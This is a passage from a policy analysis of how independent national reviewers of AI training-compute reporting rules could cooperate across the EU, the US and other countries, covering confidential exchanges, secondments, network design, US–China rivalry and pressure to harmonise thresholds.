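Such a review could find the weakness in the worked case without linking the two files. The EU's reviewer might report that several notices dated from the planning stage and that nobody had updated them. A US reviewer with access to billing records might report that customers often rent more chips at a second site after the main run ends. Neither reviewer could tell whether both findings involved the Californian developer, but the Commission wouldn't need to know that to require an update when training finishes.

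Reviewing in sequence would work better still, and the Five Eyes members have discussed it. If the EU's reviewer published first, the US reviewer would know to look at second sites. But two consecutive five-month reviews would take ten months, and the largest training run would almost quadruple in that time at fivefold annual growth.

#### Exchange of confidential findings

Reviewers need to compare files to answer some questions. If the EU's reviewer suspects that a notice is wrong, it might ask its American counterpart whether the provider's invoices support a total near 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Even a yes or no would disclose confidential information, so the laws of both jurisdictions would have to allow it. A memorandum between the offices wouldn't be enough, because it can't override a statute that limits who may receive company records.

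The gateway could start, as the Europeans' 2018 proposal suggests, with only the records that the two regulators have already exchanged. No new government would learn the company's secrets, and the reviewers could check whether both regulators had used the records for the agreed purpose. This wouldn't help much in the worked case, because the Commission and Commerce might never have exchanged anything, but a reviewer could still recommend that they exchange records.

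#### Joint inspection

In a joint inspection, staff from two reviewers would read the same logs at the same site. The foreign staff would need a right of entry, and someone would have to decide which country's law applied if they leaked a file. Compute reviewers shouldn't plan on joint inspections if five countries with long experience of sharing secrets found them infeasible.

Lending staff is more realistic. Britain's IPCO has briefly seconded someone to Canada's review agency, and the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community reports that members found short placements easier to arrange than long ones, given limited funds and clearance problems. A Canadian training engineer on loan to the EU's reviewer could work under EU rules, leave the files in Brussels, and return with a better way to check reinforcement learning.

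### Where a network of reviewers should sit

The Commission's AI Office already has contacts with officials in other governments, so it could organise talks among regulators on common forms. It shouldn't coordinate the reviewers, because an EU reviewer's main job would be to examine what the office did with companies' notices. Arranging the reviewers' meetings would let the office see which of its decisions they planned to compare with another country's.

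The international network of AI institutes is further from enforcement. After talks in San Diego in December 2025, the UK government announced that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In 2026, the members met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers topics such as choosing benchmarks and making results comparable.

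That work could help reviewers test whether a threshold has drifted. For example, California might want to know if the model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP performs as well as older models trained with more than 10^26. Results from two institutes would answer that only if both used comparable settings and scoring. But the network studies how to measure AI, not how officials use legal powers, and its members represent governments. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, wrote that its AI centre will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. That is normal for a government body, but a reviewer has to be free to report that its own government's rule doesn't work, even when the finding helps a foreign critic.

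A small separate network would therefore suit the reviewers better, with the testing institutes as outside advisers. It could rotate its host as the European group does, which costs little and avoids dependence on one government. The Five Eyes council also moved toward a rotating host in 2025. Contacts between offices also need to last when staff leave, since four of the American inspectors general who spoke at the council's 2024 meeting had left their posts by the time the summary was published.

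The European charter's process for approving joint projects would be too slow for compute reviewers, because only the chairs can approve a project and they meet once a year. Compute reviewers should be able to approve one by correspondence within a few weeks. Membership should depend on independence from the regulator and freedom to publish, so that a ministry's compliance team can't join under a new name.

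### The limits of cooperation

#### Countries without a reviewer

Many countries that host data centres may never create a compute reviewer, and a network of reviewers can't give anyone powers there. If Malaysia had none, other reviewers might ask its national auditor or data protection authority for help, though neither could necessarily read chip records. The American provider's invoices would often be the best substitute. Where no substitute exists, the report should state which part of the run nobody examined, because readers who see a map of several cooperating reviewers could otherwise assume that someone had checked everything.

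The developer and the provider in the example are both based in the United States. Until Congress creates a compute reviewer, an EU reviewer's nearest counterparts there would be the GAO and the Commerce Department's inspector general.

#### Rivalry between the United States and China

Cooperation that depends on trust between intelligence services will not extend to China. Given the purpose of its remote-access rule, the US government would be unlikely to let a reviewer discuss a suspected case with a Chinese counterpart. Chinese officials would have similar reasons to guard information about their own clusters. Reviewers in the two countries could probably exchange only published definitions and broad statistics, and even the statistics would be hard to verify.

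Rivalry between the United States and China could also restrict cooperation between friendly countries. If Malaysia's reviewer found that American customer checks were burdening local hospitals, American officials might share less information with Malaysia's regulator, because they consider the checks important to national security. Publishing the agreed questions before a parallel review begins would make it harder to dismiss the finding as a favour to China, but Malaysia would still face pressure.

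#### Companies' fear of onward sharing

A developer that reports to the Commission may worry that its figures will reach an American agency, a foreign intelligence service or a state-backed competitor. The worry is reasonable even if every office is honest. If each office holding a file has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is nearly 4 per cent with four offices and nearly 9 per cent with nine, the size of the European working group.

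Reviewers should therefore exchange findings rather than files, and each file should stay in the country that collected it. A finding such as "The total omits a later stage of training" is usually enough for another reviewer to know what to look for. Where a law does allow a file to move, it should name the recipient, limit the purpose and ban further sharing without the first country's consent. The consent requirement is again a form of originator control, and compute rules should include it as long as it can't be used to shut out the reviewers in either country. The company should also be told about the transfer so that it can object in court, unless telling it would expose an investigation.

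#### Pressure to adopt the widest rule

Cooperation may also spread the broadest version of every duty across jurisdictions. Large companies would rather fill in one form than several, and the simplest way to satisfy every government is to follow the lowest threshold and the most intrusive customer check. Officials can then argue that a wider law adds no burden because companies already comply. California might lower its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 to match the EU, and the EU might adopt American ownership checks, without either legislature deciding that local risks justified the change.

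Jurisdictions have good reason to adopt a common unit, a common form and a shared method for counting reinforcement learning compute, which would save companies work and make the figures comparable. The case for a common threshold is weaker, because a threshold determines who has to comply, and the EU and California attach different duties to theirs.

The 2018 statement called on overseers to uphold a common minimum of protection for individuals. Compute reviewers could usefully uphold a common minimum for confidentiality, purpose limits and the right to contest a demand, but they should leave thresholds to each legislature. If California's reviewer wants a lower threshold, it should have to show which models the state has missed and what officials would do with the extra reports. It should not be able to rely on the fact that Brussels already collects them.
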